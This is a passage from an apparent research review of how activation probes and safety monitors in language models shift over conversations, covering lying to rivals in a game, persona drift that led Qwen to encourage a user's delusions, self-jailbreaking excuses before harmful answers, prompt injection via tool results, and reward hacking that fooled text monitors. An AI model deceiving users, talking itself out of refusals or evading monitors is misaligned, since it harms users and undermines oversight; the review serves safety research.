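To check whether the activations still encoded the truth, Jayabahu trained probes on ally and rival trials together, with labels for the secret bit. The main test used versions of Gemma-2-9B that had learned the game through reinforcement learning and lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, the probe trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival trials, while the probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations.

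When labels overlap like this, the training data can't determine whether a probe will reverse. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the ally-trained probes still detected the truth on their rival trials, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

The evidence for a surviving truth signal also has limits. The combined probe had about twice as much training data, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so the probe may have read a copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. For a Gemma model told to deceive rivals, the combined probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which makes simple copying less likely. But the models in this version lied less consistently, and the reversal was weaker. In the original game, adding the combined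 probe's direction to the activations of the model that always lied made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. So a probe can read the truth along a direction that has little influence on what the model says.

The first Gemma 3 probe had the same flaw as the ally-trained one, because the true answers in its training data were also the expected ones. Adding opposite-day questions, a remedy similar to adding rival trials, separated truth from what the rules require, but other properties could still overlap with truth. On opposite day, both sides know the answers are false, whereas the assistant in the chakras conversation presents its claims sincerely. A direction that tracks what the current speaker would sincerely claim could therefore fit all the training data and still reverse on chakra questions.

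Jayabahu found a similar limit. A probe trained on both kinds of trial in the original game fell to 0.282 in the harder version for one model, while a new probe trained on the harder version reached 1.000. The truth about chakras may likewise have remained readable in Gemma's activations after the conversation. One could check by training a probe on labelled answers from several such conversations and testing it on a conversation left out of training.

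In the game, much of the apparent change in how Llama-3.1-8B represented truth came from retraining the probe. Jayabahu gave the model 15 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. New probes trained for each version had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, so some instructions appeared to reverse the model's representation of truth. But a single probe trained on one version scored at least 0.875 on all the others. In the most extreme case, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986 on the same trials, although both were perfect on allies. Retraining can't explain Gemma's reversals, because Lampinen and colleagues applied one fixed probe throughout each conversation, so those reversals must come from changes in Gemma's activations.

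### Shifts that keep the order

Conversations can also move readings without reversing them. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes for four states: happy or sad, interested or bored, focused or distracted, and impulsive or planning. They applied the probes to eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. Most topics were everyday ones, such as planning a trip or repairing a tap.

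Average readings changed significantly between the first and last turn in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and state. On average, readings for happiness, interest and focus fell by between 0.33 and 0.63 standard deviations, and those for impulsivity rose by 0.64. The largest change came between the first two turns. Each reading came from a new reply rather than the same text, so some of these changes may correctly reflect a change in how the models wrote.

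The researchers then checked whether the probes still worked inside the conversations. They regenerated replies after adding an instruction such as "Please respond in the happiest way possible", deleted the instruction, and read the probe on the new reply. Replies written under opposite instructions scored in the right order in all 32 combinations, and the difference was significant in 31. The typical gap between their scores ranged from 2.0 to 6.7 standard deviations depending on the state, several times the average shift over ten turns. The gap was somewhat smaller after the first turn for interest and impulsivity.

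In these conversations, adjusting a threshold could correct for much of the movement, but no threshold would have fixed the chakra readings. This test was easier, though, because happy and sad replies contain different words, while the Gemma probe had to classify the same "Yes" or "No" in different contexts. The everyday conversations also didn't give the models a role in which happiness would mean something else. The two results are compatible and suggest that the content of a conversation matters more than its length.

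Martorell and Bianchi also found that asking a question changes a probe's readings. They compared readings at the first token of the model's answer to a rating question with readings at the first token of its reply to the user's real next message. The median difference was 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply had just as large an effect. The Gemma experiments depend on asking questions, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that the questions might change the model's state. A change that affects both answers equally cancels out of the margin, but a question that caused Gemma to switch roles could still affect the margin.

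### Moving away from the assistant persona

If reversed readings come from role-play, the change of role should be observable separately. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built a direction for this purpose in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over its replies for each role. The axis is the average activation when the model answers as its usual self minus the average over the roles. A lower position along it means the model is behaving less like the default assistant.

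They then had other language models play users in four areas, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each. The three models stayed near their usual position when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Messages that pressed a model to reflect on its own nature, or that revealed emotional distress, tended to come before the lowest positions. Requests for practical instructions kept the model close to its usual position.

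The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the model's next reply, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before. This fits the quick swings in the Gemma argument. The model's earlier replies could still have had an influence, because the simulated users wrote their messages in response to them.

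A change of role in one turn also predicted behaviour in the next. The researchers put each model in one of the 275 roles, asked it an unrelated question, and followed with a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The specific role also mattered, since models playing demons complied more often than models playing angels, though both roles were about equally far from the assistant.

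In one case study, a user talks with Qwen about whether it is conscious. Qwen is cautious at first, moves away from the assistant end of the axis as the user pushes back, and finally encourages the user's delusions even though the user's family is worried. The topic is close to that of the Gemma experiment, but Lu and colleagues did not run a truth probe, so it remains unknown whether a model's position on the axis predicts when its factuality readings reverse.

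To test whether the movement causes the behaviour, they limited how far activations could go. With v as the axis (scaled to length one) and τ as the lowest position allowed, they replaced each activation h with

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 2 and the activation's position h · v is 0.5, the minimum is −1.5, so the formula adds 1.5v and raises the position to 2. Activations already above τ stay the same. Applying this at several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on standard tests.

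The researchers also replayed the consciousness conversation with the limit in place and the user's messages unchanged. Qwen stayed cautious and no longer supported the delusions. Its later replies may have improved partly because its earlier ones had changed too, so the context no longer contained the unrestricted model's claims.

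## Reasoning that lowers a model's own harmfulness signal

A user supplied much of the pressure in the conversations with Gemma and Qwen, but a model that writes out its reasoning can change its own readings without pressure from a user. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open models further trained on mathematics, science or programming problems. Given a plainly harmful request, these models often invented an innocent reason for it in their chain of thought and then helped. As they wrote the excuse, their activations decreased along a direction that Yong and Bach call perceived harmfulness.

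### Excuses that no user offered

In one example, a user asks for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model writes in its chain of thought that this is a serious crime, but that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggests this. It then writes the plan. In other chains of thought, the model writes that the user may be writing a story or doing research, or that a legal exception may apply. Yong and Bach call it self-jailbreaking when a model's own reasoning leads it to override its safety training, although the user hasn't tried to trick it. The excuses often resemble the ones people use to trick models.

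The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models these nine were built from gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. Between 20% and 60% of the reasoning models' harmful answers followed at least one excuse, so self-jailbreaking accounts for only part of the lost safety. GPT-5 labelled the excuses. On 250 chains of thought that the researchers had also labelled by hand, it found 93.0% of those containing an excuse, and 93.9% of the ones it flagged did contain one.

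They looked most closely at s1.1-7B, a version of the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained further on 1,000 worked problems. The problems contained none of the phrases typical of the excuses, such as "maybe the user", so the model can't have copied those phrases from the problems.

The models could still recognise harm. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, they also correctly stated in their reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked three of the models after each request whether it was safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" for 95% to 99% of the requests.

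### Two directions and a score for every sentence

To find the directions, Yong and Bach used 100 questions from a benchmark of requests that may sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. They wrote five pairs of opposite system prompts for each direction. For compliance, they told the model to help with everything in one prompt of each pair and to refuse everything in the other. For perceived harmfulness, they had the model classify each question and told it to treat every request as harmful in one prompt and as benign in the other.

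They kept only the replies that followed the instruction and averaged the activations over each reply's tokens. The compliance direction is the average for helpful replies minus the average for refusals. The harmfulness direction is the average for "unsafe" verdicts minus the average for "safe" ones.

This gives a direction v_l for every layer l. At the last token of each sentence in a chain of thought, the score at that layer is

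s_l = (h_l · v_l) / |V|

where h_l is the activation and V is all the layers' directions joined into one long vector. The effect of a sentence is the change in s_l from the end of the previous sentence to the end of this one, averaged over the layers.

Suppose a model has two layers, with directions (3, 0) and (0, 4), so that |V| = 5. Before an excuse, the activations are (2, 1) and (1, 3), which score 1.2 and 2.4. After the excuse, they are (1, 1) and (1, 2), which score 0.6 and 1.6. The changes are −0.6 and −0.8, so the excuse's effect is their average, −0.7.

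This is fairly close to a measurement of drift, but not an exact one, because the two readings come from different tokens. Most sentences end in a full stop or a question mark, which carries little information about harm by itself, so most of the change probably comes through attention to the words before it.

One request is for instructions on creating a website that promotes white supremacy. The model's reasoning is 26 sentences long. In the sixth, it writes that promoting hate is illegal in many places, and in the seventh it suggests making a mock website for education. Later it supposes that the user is curious, needs material for a story or is a student researching extremism. Perceived harmfulness tends to fall at these excuses, and compliance tends to rise. In its final answer, the model calls such a site illegal and unethical, then gives steps for building a "mock" one.

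### Replacing a single sentence

One chain of thought can't show that the excuses caused the fall, since the reading might have dropped anyway as the reasoning got longer. Yong and Bach therefore went back to the point just before an excuse and had the model write that sentence again, repeating this until GPT-5 no longer classified the result as an excuse. All the earlier text stayed the same. Over 102 instances, the average changes were:

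| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original excuse | 3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Replacement | −0.2 ± 0.7 | 0.1 ± 0.5 |

The request and the earlier reasoning were identical for both sentences, so they can't explain this difference. The effect appeared for all six types of excuse the researchers distinguished. Perceived harmfulness fell most, by 4.1, when the model assumed good intentions, and least, by 1.9, when it speculated about the law.

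However, an excuse and its replacement differ in vocabulary as well as purpose. Excuses tend to contain words such as "student", "story" and "educational", which might lower the reading by themselves, much as the summary of a fraud trial raised the lie detector's score in the backup example. A stricter control would keep those words but remove the justification. For instance, it could say that a student might find the website and come to harm.

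The test also covers only the immediate effect on the readings. It doesn't show whether replacing the excuse changes the final answer, or how long the change in the readings lasts. Placing a fixed sentence after the reasoning would be a better test of how long it lasts.

In a separate experiment that did measure answers, the researchers appended s1.1-7B's excuses to harmful requests. The original Qwen model and models from other families then complied more often, even though they hadn't written the excuses.

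### Restoring the signal

Yong and Bach next steered s1.1-7B by adding the harmfulness direction to its activations from the end of an excuse onwards. Without steering, about 90% of the answers scored 3 out of 5 for harmfulness, the score for an accurate outline with some specific details. Stronger steering produced more refusals. Subtracting the compliance direction also restored refusals.

The harmfulness direction clearly influences what the model does, whereas steering along the truth direction in Jayabahu's game made almost none of the lying model's answers truthful. The steering result is weaker evidence that the fall in the harmfulness reading caused the harmful answers, because steering hard enough towards "harmful" might make a model refuse many requests, whether or not it had excused them first.

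Perceived harmfulness and compliance seem largely separate. Their directions are nearly at right angles (cosine about 0.1), and steering along them has different effects. When the model was asked only to help classify a harmful request, steering against compliance made it refuse the task, while steering against perceived harmfulness made it answer that the request was safe. The harmfulness direction thus affects the model's verdict as well as its willingness to help.

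The researchers added 50 examples of reasoning about safety policies to the 1,000 worked problems and trained the Qwen model again. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and from 90.7% to 19.7% on a harder set of adversarial prompts. The model did about as well as before on mathematics and science tests.

About 37% of the new model's safe responses still contained an excuse. The model's compliance score was lower before it started reasoning, and Yong and Bach think this made the excuses ineffective. If excuses still lower perceived harmfulness in this model, the harmfulness reading will often fall before a refusal, so a fall would be a poor predictor of a harmful answer.

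### Instances, directions and signs

The paper leaves unclear how the 102 instances relate to the 250 hand-labelled chains of thought, and whether an instance is a whole chain of thought or one sentence. The instances were chosen because they contain an excuse, which makes sense for measuring what excuses do, but nearly all of them also led to harmful answers when the steering experiments ran them without steering. The sample therefore consists mostly of excuses that worked. Excuses that failed may have changed the readings less, in which case −2.9 overstates the typical effect.

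Another problem is that both directions came from the original Qwen model, which Yong and Bach used because it follows system prompts better than s1.1-7B does. The steering results show that the directions still influence s1.1-7B after its extra training, but a direction that steers well may not give accurate readings. The directions also came from replies to single questions, while the readings came from the middle of a chain of thought. This difference may matter, because Bigelow and colleagues found that one added exchange sharply turned their psychopathy vector.

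It is also uncertain what the harmfulness direction represents. Both sets of replies answered the same kinds of questions, and only the instructions determined whether the verdict was "safe" or "unsafe". The direction could track the model's judgement, the instruction to reach that judgement, or those two words. The data don't separate these possibilities, just as Jayabahu's ally trials didn't separate the truth from the required answer.

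The paper is also inconsistent about the sign of the score. The direction points from "safe" to "unsafe", so a higher score should mean more perceived harm. The average change of −2.9 and the steering results fit this. But in their account of the white supremacy example, Yong and Bach treat negative scores as recognition of harm, and they say scores "decrease" when they become less negative, which is an increase. Elsewhere they take negative scores to mean that the model perceives a request as safe. The account of the example is probably the mistake, because adding the direction leads to refusals.

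The compliance results have a similar problem. The text describes s1.1-7B's score before reasoning as strongly positive, but the plot's axis runs from −40 to 0 in the version that Yong and Bach published in 2026.

The level of the score matters more than these slips for a monitor, because a monitor with a fixed threshold depends on it. Before any reasoning, the harmful requests had negative harmfulness scores, as though they were safe. When the researchers built the direction from the tokens of the prompt instead of the reply, the same requests had strongly positive scores. Scores from both versions fell at the excuses in the white supremacy example, so the changes seem more reliable than the levels.

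### A misreading or a changed assessment

The low reading is an error if the monitor is meant to detect harmful requests, because a request to steal card details is as harmful after the excuse as before it, though the reading may accurately reflect the model's current assessment of the request. In either case, the monitor would not help an operator who relies on high readings to stop harmful answers, because the reading falls just as the model moves towards helping.

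The models classified requests with 95% to 99% accuracy, but the researchers asked them to do so straight after the request, before they had written any excuse. The accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the models' assessment changed later. Asking after the excuse would be more informative. An answer of "safe" would agree with the low reading, while "unsafe" would suggest that the reading was wrong. Researchers should take the monitor's reading before asking, because questions can change readings too, as Martorell and Bianchi found.

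The white supremacy example is ambiguous. The reasoning returns to the harm several times after the first excuses, and the answer still calls the site illegal. The model may have begun to assess a different task, making a mock site for education, and found that one less harmful, while its assessment of the original request stayed the same. A single score can't distinguish this from a change in how harmful the model judged the original request to be.

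Evidence from another model suggests that reasoning doesn't remove the harm signal altogether. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harmfulness direction for Qwen3-4B from harmful requests and ordinary instructions. The two kinds of input stayed clearly separate across tokens and layers, whether reasoning was on or off. Yet the model gave harmful answers to 22.9% of harmful requests with reasoning and 15.4% without.

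A second direction, for refusing rather than complying, separated refusals from harmful answers when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, the readings for the two overlapped within the chain of thought. Reasoning therefore seems to have made the model's decision harder to read while leaving the harmfulness of the request readable.

Yan and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Yong and Bach. Yan and colleagues averaged over many tokens of reasoning, which could hide a drop in the harmfulness score at one sentence. Harmful requests and ordinary instructions also differ in topic, so they are easy to separate. A drop of 2.9 may still leave a harmful request scoring well above a harmless one, and the sentence-replacement test included no harmless requests for comparison.

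Probes can remain useful after the text looks harmless. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reports that probes still detected most reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) after models had learned to write reasoning that fooled a text-based monitor.

### A sudden drop at the end of the reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They trained a linear probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the reasoning of several models. In models that often gave harmful answers, the refusal score rose and stayed about as high as in safer models of the same family, then fell sharply only at the last few tokens before the answer. Such a short drop would barely change a monitor's average score over the whole chain of thought.

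The drop is useful for studying drift because it occurs at the fixed markers that close the reasoning. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and inserted the markers early, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often. The request and the markers were the same, so the difference probably came from the reasoning between them.

Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that each compute attention separately. At the closing markers, these heads bring in information from earlier text that lowers the refusal score. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced harmful answers to below 10% in poorly aligned models.

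The two groups measured different things, so perceived harm could fade gradually and refusal could still drop suddenly. Yin and colleagues' probe may also have learned something other than refusal. Its positive examples came from harmful requests and its negative ones from ordinary chats, so a high score could partly reflect a harmful topic. The high scores during the reasoning would then be consistent with the finding that Qwen3-4B's harm signal survives, but they would be weaker evidence that the models' tendency to refuse lasted until the last moment.

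### How much of a refusal the text carries

If reasoning can weaken a refusal, it should also be able to sustain one. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Single Direction* with 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally refuses. They steered the model's activations away from refusal and varied how they treated its chain of thought.

| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests the model complied with |
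|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original, kept fixed | 39–43% |
| Away from refusal | Removed | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Rewritten during steering | 94% |
| None | Replay of the rewritten version | 48% |

The 48% compliance rate is the clearest evidence that text can produce the effect. Steering shaped the rewritten reasoning, but the researchers stopped steering before the model answered. The request and the model's weights were the same as in the first condition, where the model refused everything, so the different reasoning text must have caused the change. The text didn't account for the whole effect, because compliance was 94% when steering continued during the answer.

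The original reasoning seems to have helped the model keep refusing. With the same steering direction, compliance was 39% when that reasoning stayed in place and 70% when the researchers removed it. They did not test removing the reasoning without steering, so some of the increase could come from the removal alone rather than from its interaction with steering.

These rates measure the behaviour of one model, and the experiment didn't record what a monitor would have read. Yang and colleagues noticed that the original reasoning tended to include ethical objections that the rewritten reasoning left out. They didn't check this in every case or test whether deleting the objections alone would change the answers.

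In most of the other experiments, reasoning made models less safe. The choice of requests probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model refused, so the original reasoning had always led to a refusal. Yong and Bach's sentence test used chains of thought that contained excuses. The effect of reasoning on a refusal evidently depends on what the reasoning contains.

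### Where the decision forms

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the part of the reasoning that determines whether a model refuses or helps. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. A program scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full, specific help.

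Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same chain of thought. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason about safety policies, the average standard deviation was 0.003 once the reasoning was fixed. The variation was small even without this, because the model refused most prompts.

The researchers then chose 32 prompts per model where the reasoning clearly determined the outcome, and studied two of the models in detail. They cut each chain of thought off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model finish the response ten times from each point. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model Yang and colleagues used, the first sentence often settled the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

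Very similar openings to the reasoning could lead to opposite outcomes. One prompt was a request to teach someone how to commit identity theft. The model's answers scored 0.98 on average over 15 attempts when its reasoning began with an attempt to work out how someone might do this, and 0 when it began by noting that someone was asking how to do it. The same openings had broadly similar effects in another model trained on the same teacher model's outputs.

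This complicates the account of self-jailbreaking. In the white supremacy example, s1.1-7B's reasoning begins with a statement that the model needs to figure out how to create the site, before any excuse appears. That resembles the opening that led to compliance. If s1.1-7B works like the distilled model, its excuses may come after the outcome is mostly settled, and the fall in perceived harmfulness may result from the decision to comply. Steering could still reverse the outcome after an excuse, but it edits the activations directly, so it doesn't show that ordinary text could have done the same.

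To help settle this, researchers could have s1.1-7B finish its response many times from just before and just after each excuse. If compliance is already near its final level before the first excuse, the excuses can't explain much of it. The answer may differ for models like GPT-OSS-20B, where later sentences seem to matter more. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may copy the form of deliberation without all of its function, but their two models also differ in size, so the comparison can't establish that distillation is the cause.

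## Whether the model registers who wrote the earlier text

The excuses s1.1-7B wrote also made other models more compliant, and a replayed conversation reversed Gemma's readings about as well as one Gemma had helped to write. These results are easier to explain if a model's activations carry little information about who wrote a passage. The chat template labels the speaker of every message, but the activations may depend more on how the text sounds. If so, a web page or another tool result could move a monitor's readings much as the model's own words do.

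### Probes that can learn only from the tags

A chat template places each message between role tags, which are tokens that label it as the system prompt, a user's message, the model's reasoning, its visible reply or a tool's output. A probe trained on ordinary conversations might learn the style of each role instead of the effect of these tags, because users mostly ask questions and reasoning mostly sounds like analysis.

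Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, removed this overlap. For each model they took 250 passages of text that didn't come from chats and wrapped every passage in the tags of each of the five roles. The words were the same in all five versions, so only the tags could tell the roles apart. For each layer, they fitted a classifier that turns a token's activation h into a probability for every role r:

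P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

This classifier extends the earlier linear probe to several classes, with a separate direction w_r for each role. The researchers left out the activations at the tags themselves, so the classifier had to learn how the tags affect the text between them. In many models the visible reply comes after a block of reasoning, so a probe could recognise a reply by its distance from the start of that block. The researchers added random filler of varying length to make that distance uninformative.

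### Style outweighs the tags

Ye and colleagues then applied the middle-layer probe to a conversation in which GPT-OSS-20B gives a beginner advice on growing tomatoes. They ran the conversation with three sets of tags and averaged the readings over the tokens of the model's reasoning:

| Tags | Probability of the "own reasoning" role |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around the whole conversation | 85% |

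With correct tags, the user's messages scored 3% for the reasoning role and the model's visible replies 5%. With user tags around everything, the reasoning scored only 2% for the user role. The directions that the probe learned from tags evidently also respond to the style of reasoning, even without tags.

A single conversation about tomatoes is thin evidence, so the researchers repeated the test with user messages from 200 real conversations and four models, each of which wrote its own replies. This time they compared the correct tags with tool tags around the whole conversation. These are the average readings for the text that users had written:

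| Model | User role, correct tags | Tool role, correct tags | User role, tool tags | Tool role, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The models' own replies resisted the false label even more. Inside tool tags, they still scored between 85% and 98% for the visible-reply role.

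The tags do have some effect. The probes identified them accurately on neutral text, and the table shows that they influence readings on conversations too. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average user reading was about 20 times the tool reading with correct tags, and still about 4 times with tool tags.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has no separate representations for text tagged as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning. Their measurements support the weaker claim that the two overlap along the directions these probes use. All the training text was neutral, so nothing in it pushed the probes to ignore style. As with Jayabahu's ally trials, another direction in the same activations might separate the two properties. One could look for it by training probes on text in each role's style, placed inside every kind of tag.

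Still, the results suggest that a tool result can resemble another kind of text in the model's activations. If an agent opens a forum page that includes another model's chain of thought, that passage may register as the agent's own reasoning, and a question elsewhere on the page may register as a user request. A monitor trained on models' reasoning might use a direction that overlaps with the reasoning role, so its score would depend partly on the style of the page. Ye and colleagues didn't run such a monitor, so the size of this effect is unknown.

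Some behavioural evidence also suggests that the label matters little. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) describes a 500-question test in which a search agent running on GPT-5-mini sometimes answered without opening the documents it had found. Inserting the top passage raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points as a tool result and by 4.4 as a user message, a difference that wasn't significant. Accuracy rose by 8.2 points when the agent itself issued the call to read the passage, so having that call in the agent's own turn may matter more than the label on the returned text.

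### Asking models which turns were theirs

Some models can nonetheless sometimes report that an earlier turn wasn't theirs. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with 1,527 harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. For each model, they kept the questions it answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text that favoured the other option, as part of a chain of thought, the opening of a reply or a complete earlier reply. In the basic version, the model being tested had written this text itself in a separate request.

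After the model continued from the inserted text, the researchers asked it whether any of its earlier content came from tampering. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" at once, without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 9% to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on where the text was inserted, and never did so for untampered text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on tampered and untampered text, was between 55% and 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Four of the eight models almost never flagged an insertion. One was Gemma 3 27B, the model whose factuality readings reversed.

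The wording of the question made a large difference, so a single detection rate is weak evidence of what a model can do. In a separate comparison on inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 72% with the standard question. It rose to 86% when the question explained how prefilling works and which signs to look for, and to 96% when the model could reason before answering. For complete earlier replies, the same changes raised accuracy from near chance to about 70%. A plainer question, "was every word in your previous turns actually written by you?", gave lower accuracy than the standard one in every case. Warning the model at the start of the conversation about insertions raised its detection rate by 24 to 28 percentage points.

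Wang and colleagues also had other models rephrase the inserted text without changing its argument. The rephrasing multiplied the odds that Opus 4.5 would answer "not me" by 4.7, while text that argued against the model's preference multiplied them by only 1.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 was even more sensitive to the rephrasing, but Gemini 3 Flash was not sensitive to it. However, whether a model went back to its usual answer depended strongly on which option the text favoured and very little on who had phrased it. A model that abandons an inserted opinion therefore hasn't necessarily recognised it as someone else's.

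Part of the apparent skill comes from formatting. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged inserted reasoning, it pointed to an unusual structure in 97% of cases, mostly a visible thinking tag that it rarely writes when answering casual questions. In longer agent transcripts, it sometimes cited hidden tags that the testing software had accidentally added to GPT-5.2's messages. The model's explanations may not identify why it answered as it did, but removing the tags changed the results, which is direct evidence that the tags affected its answers.

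In another test, the researchers replaced one assistant turn in ordinary conversations, so that all 14 models judged the same material. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an AUROC of 0.80. When the researchers just asked the models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on a replaced turn, and they rarely did.

### Roles, authors and plans

Role probe readings that follow style are compatible with models' reports of authorship, because different authors can write in the same role. A role probe can assign text only to the roles it was trained on. A reply by GPT-4o-mini placed in Claude's turn should score as an assistant's reply because it sounds like one, but the score doesn't show which assistant wrote it. Smaller differences in style can still show this, and the rephrasing results suggest that Claude models use them.

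Activations contain some information about who wrote a text. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that linear classifiers can separate a model's own summaries from human ones, even when the summaries are very short. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that telling two models apart is much harder. A method based on final-layer activations distinguished Qwen's texts from human texts with 99.5% accuracy, but from Llama's texts with only 65.7%. Qwen's own answers were right 46% and 32% of the time, respectively.

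Models can also compare a reply with what they were about to write. According to *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), the activations at the user's tokens already contain information about the topic of the coming reply. The researchers inserted a reply about a specific topic after a vague prompt, and the model correctly flagged it as not its own. They then replaced the stored keys and values at the user's tokens with those from a prompt that asked for that topic, and the model stopped flagging the reply. Mismatched keys and values made the model disown a reply it had written.

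Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found something similar with a single word. When Lindsey prefilled a reply with the out-of-place word "bread", the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector for "bread" to the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intended.

These experiments are consistent with the rule that identical tokens give identical activations. An inserted reply is detectable because it fits poorly with the earlier text, so a reply that exactly matches what the model would have written can't be detected. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, the model compared the plan with the reply just before giving its verdict. This timing may explain why models seldom mention insertions unless asked. A monitor that reads activations on the inserted text may therefore not detect that the model didn't write it,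 even if the model can report the insertion a moment later.

Activations can also contain information that a model's answers don't use. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had six open models judge whether German texts were written by people or by AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, as did simple classifiers based on word sequences. The models' answers separated them poorly, and often ranked human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. Training the base models to be assistants made their answers less accurate on average. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own chat messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. A model's failure to recognise its own text is therefore weak evidence that a monitor's readings don't depend on who wrote the text.

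Some monitors work well on text that the monitored model didn't write. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed Gemini's agent runs through GLM-4.7-Flash and read GLM's activations. A probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979, so the signal didn't depend on GLM having written the text. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9% of the runs with falsification.

### How tool results affect a monitor

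The role probes read the tool text itself, but operators often want to monitor what the model does next. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* that the activation just before a model's next turn shows whether a tool result contained a planted instruction. This was true even of base models, which have had no training as assistants.

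The most direct test of whether changed tool results disturb a monitor built for another purpose comes from Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* They had three models carry out office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and trained probes to predict whether the next tool call would be wrong. The probes read the last token before the call. Bhandari and Lingthep trained them only on ordinary runs and tested them on tasks left out of training, both in ordinary runs and under three kinds of attack. The AUROCs were:

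| Model | Ordinary runs | Prompt injection | Tool poisoning | System override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.699 | 0.676 | 0.711 | 0.621 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.575 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 | 0.702 | 0.731 | 0.431 |

The probes were mediocre to begin with, but planted instructions and poisoned tools hardly changed how well they ranked the calls. Attempts to override the system prompt worsened the ranking more. In those runs, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B tended to score wrong calls slightly below correct ones. The errors were still detectable from the model's uncertainty about the tokens of its call, with an AUROC of 0.758. This comparison somewhat favours the uncertainty measure, which uses the call itself, while the probe reads only what comes before it.

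The stable AUROCs don't show that an operator could keep the same threshold. The models also made different calls across conditions, so the table doesn't separate drift from changes in behaviour.

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) kept the history fixed by replaying recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They added attack text to the tool result at one step of each task. A probe trained to detect this addition reached an AUROC of 0.771, while a classifier that used only four numbers, including the prompt's length and how much longer it was than the clean version, reached 1.000. A real monitor wouldn't know that difference, but the result means the probe may have responded to the extra length rather than to the meaning of the attack. Li and colleagues left testing this with harmless additions of the same length to future work.

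The meaning of a retrieved document probably matters too. Adarsh and colleagues found that relevant documents generally changed the difference between true and false activations more than random or irrelevant text did. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) compares otherwise identical prompts with and without a retrieved page, using questions about footballers who have changed clubs. The page raised the internal score of the player's new club even when the model then named the old one. In those failures, the old club's score didn't fall enough for the new club's to overtake it, so a reading can shift toward the correct answer without changing the answer the model gives.

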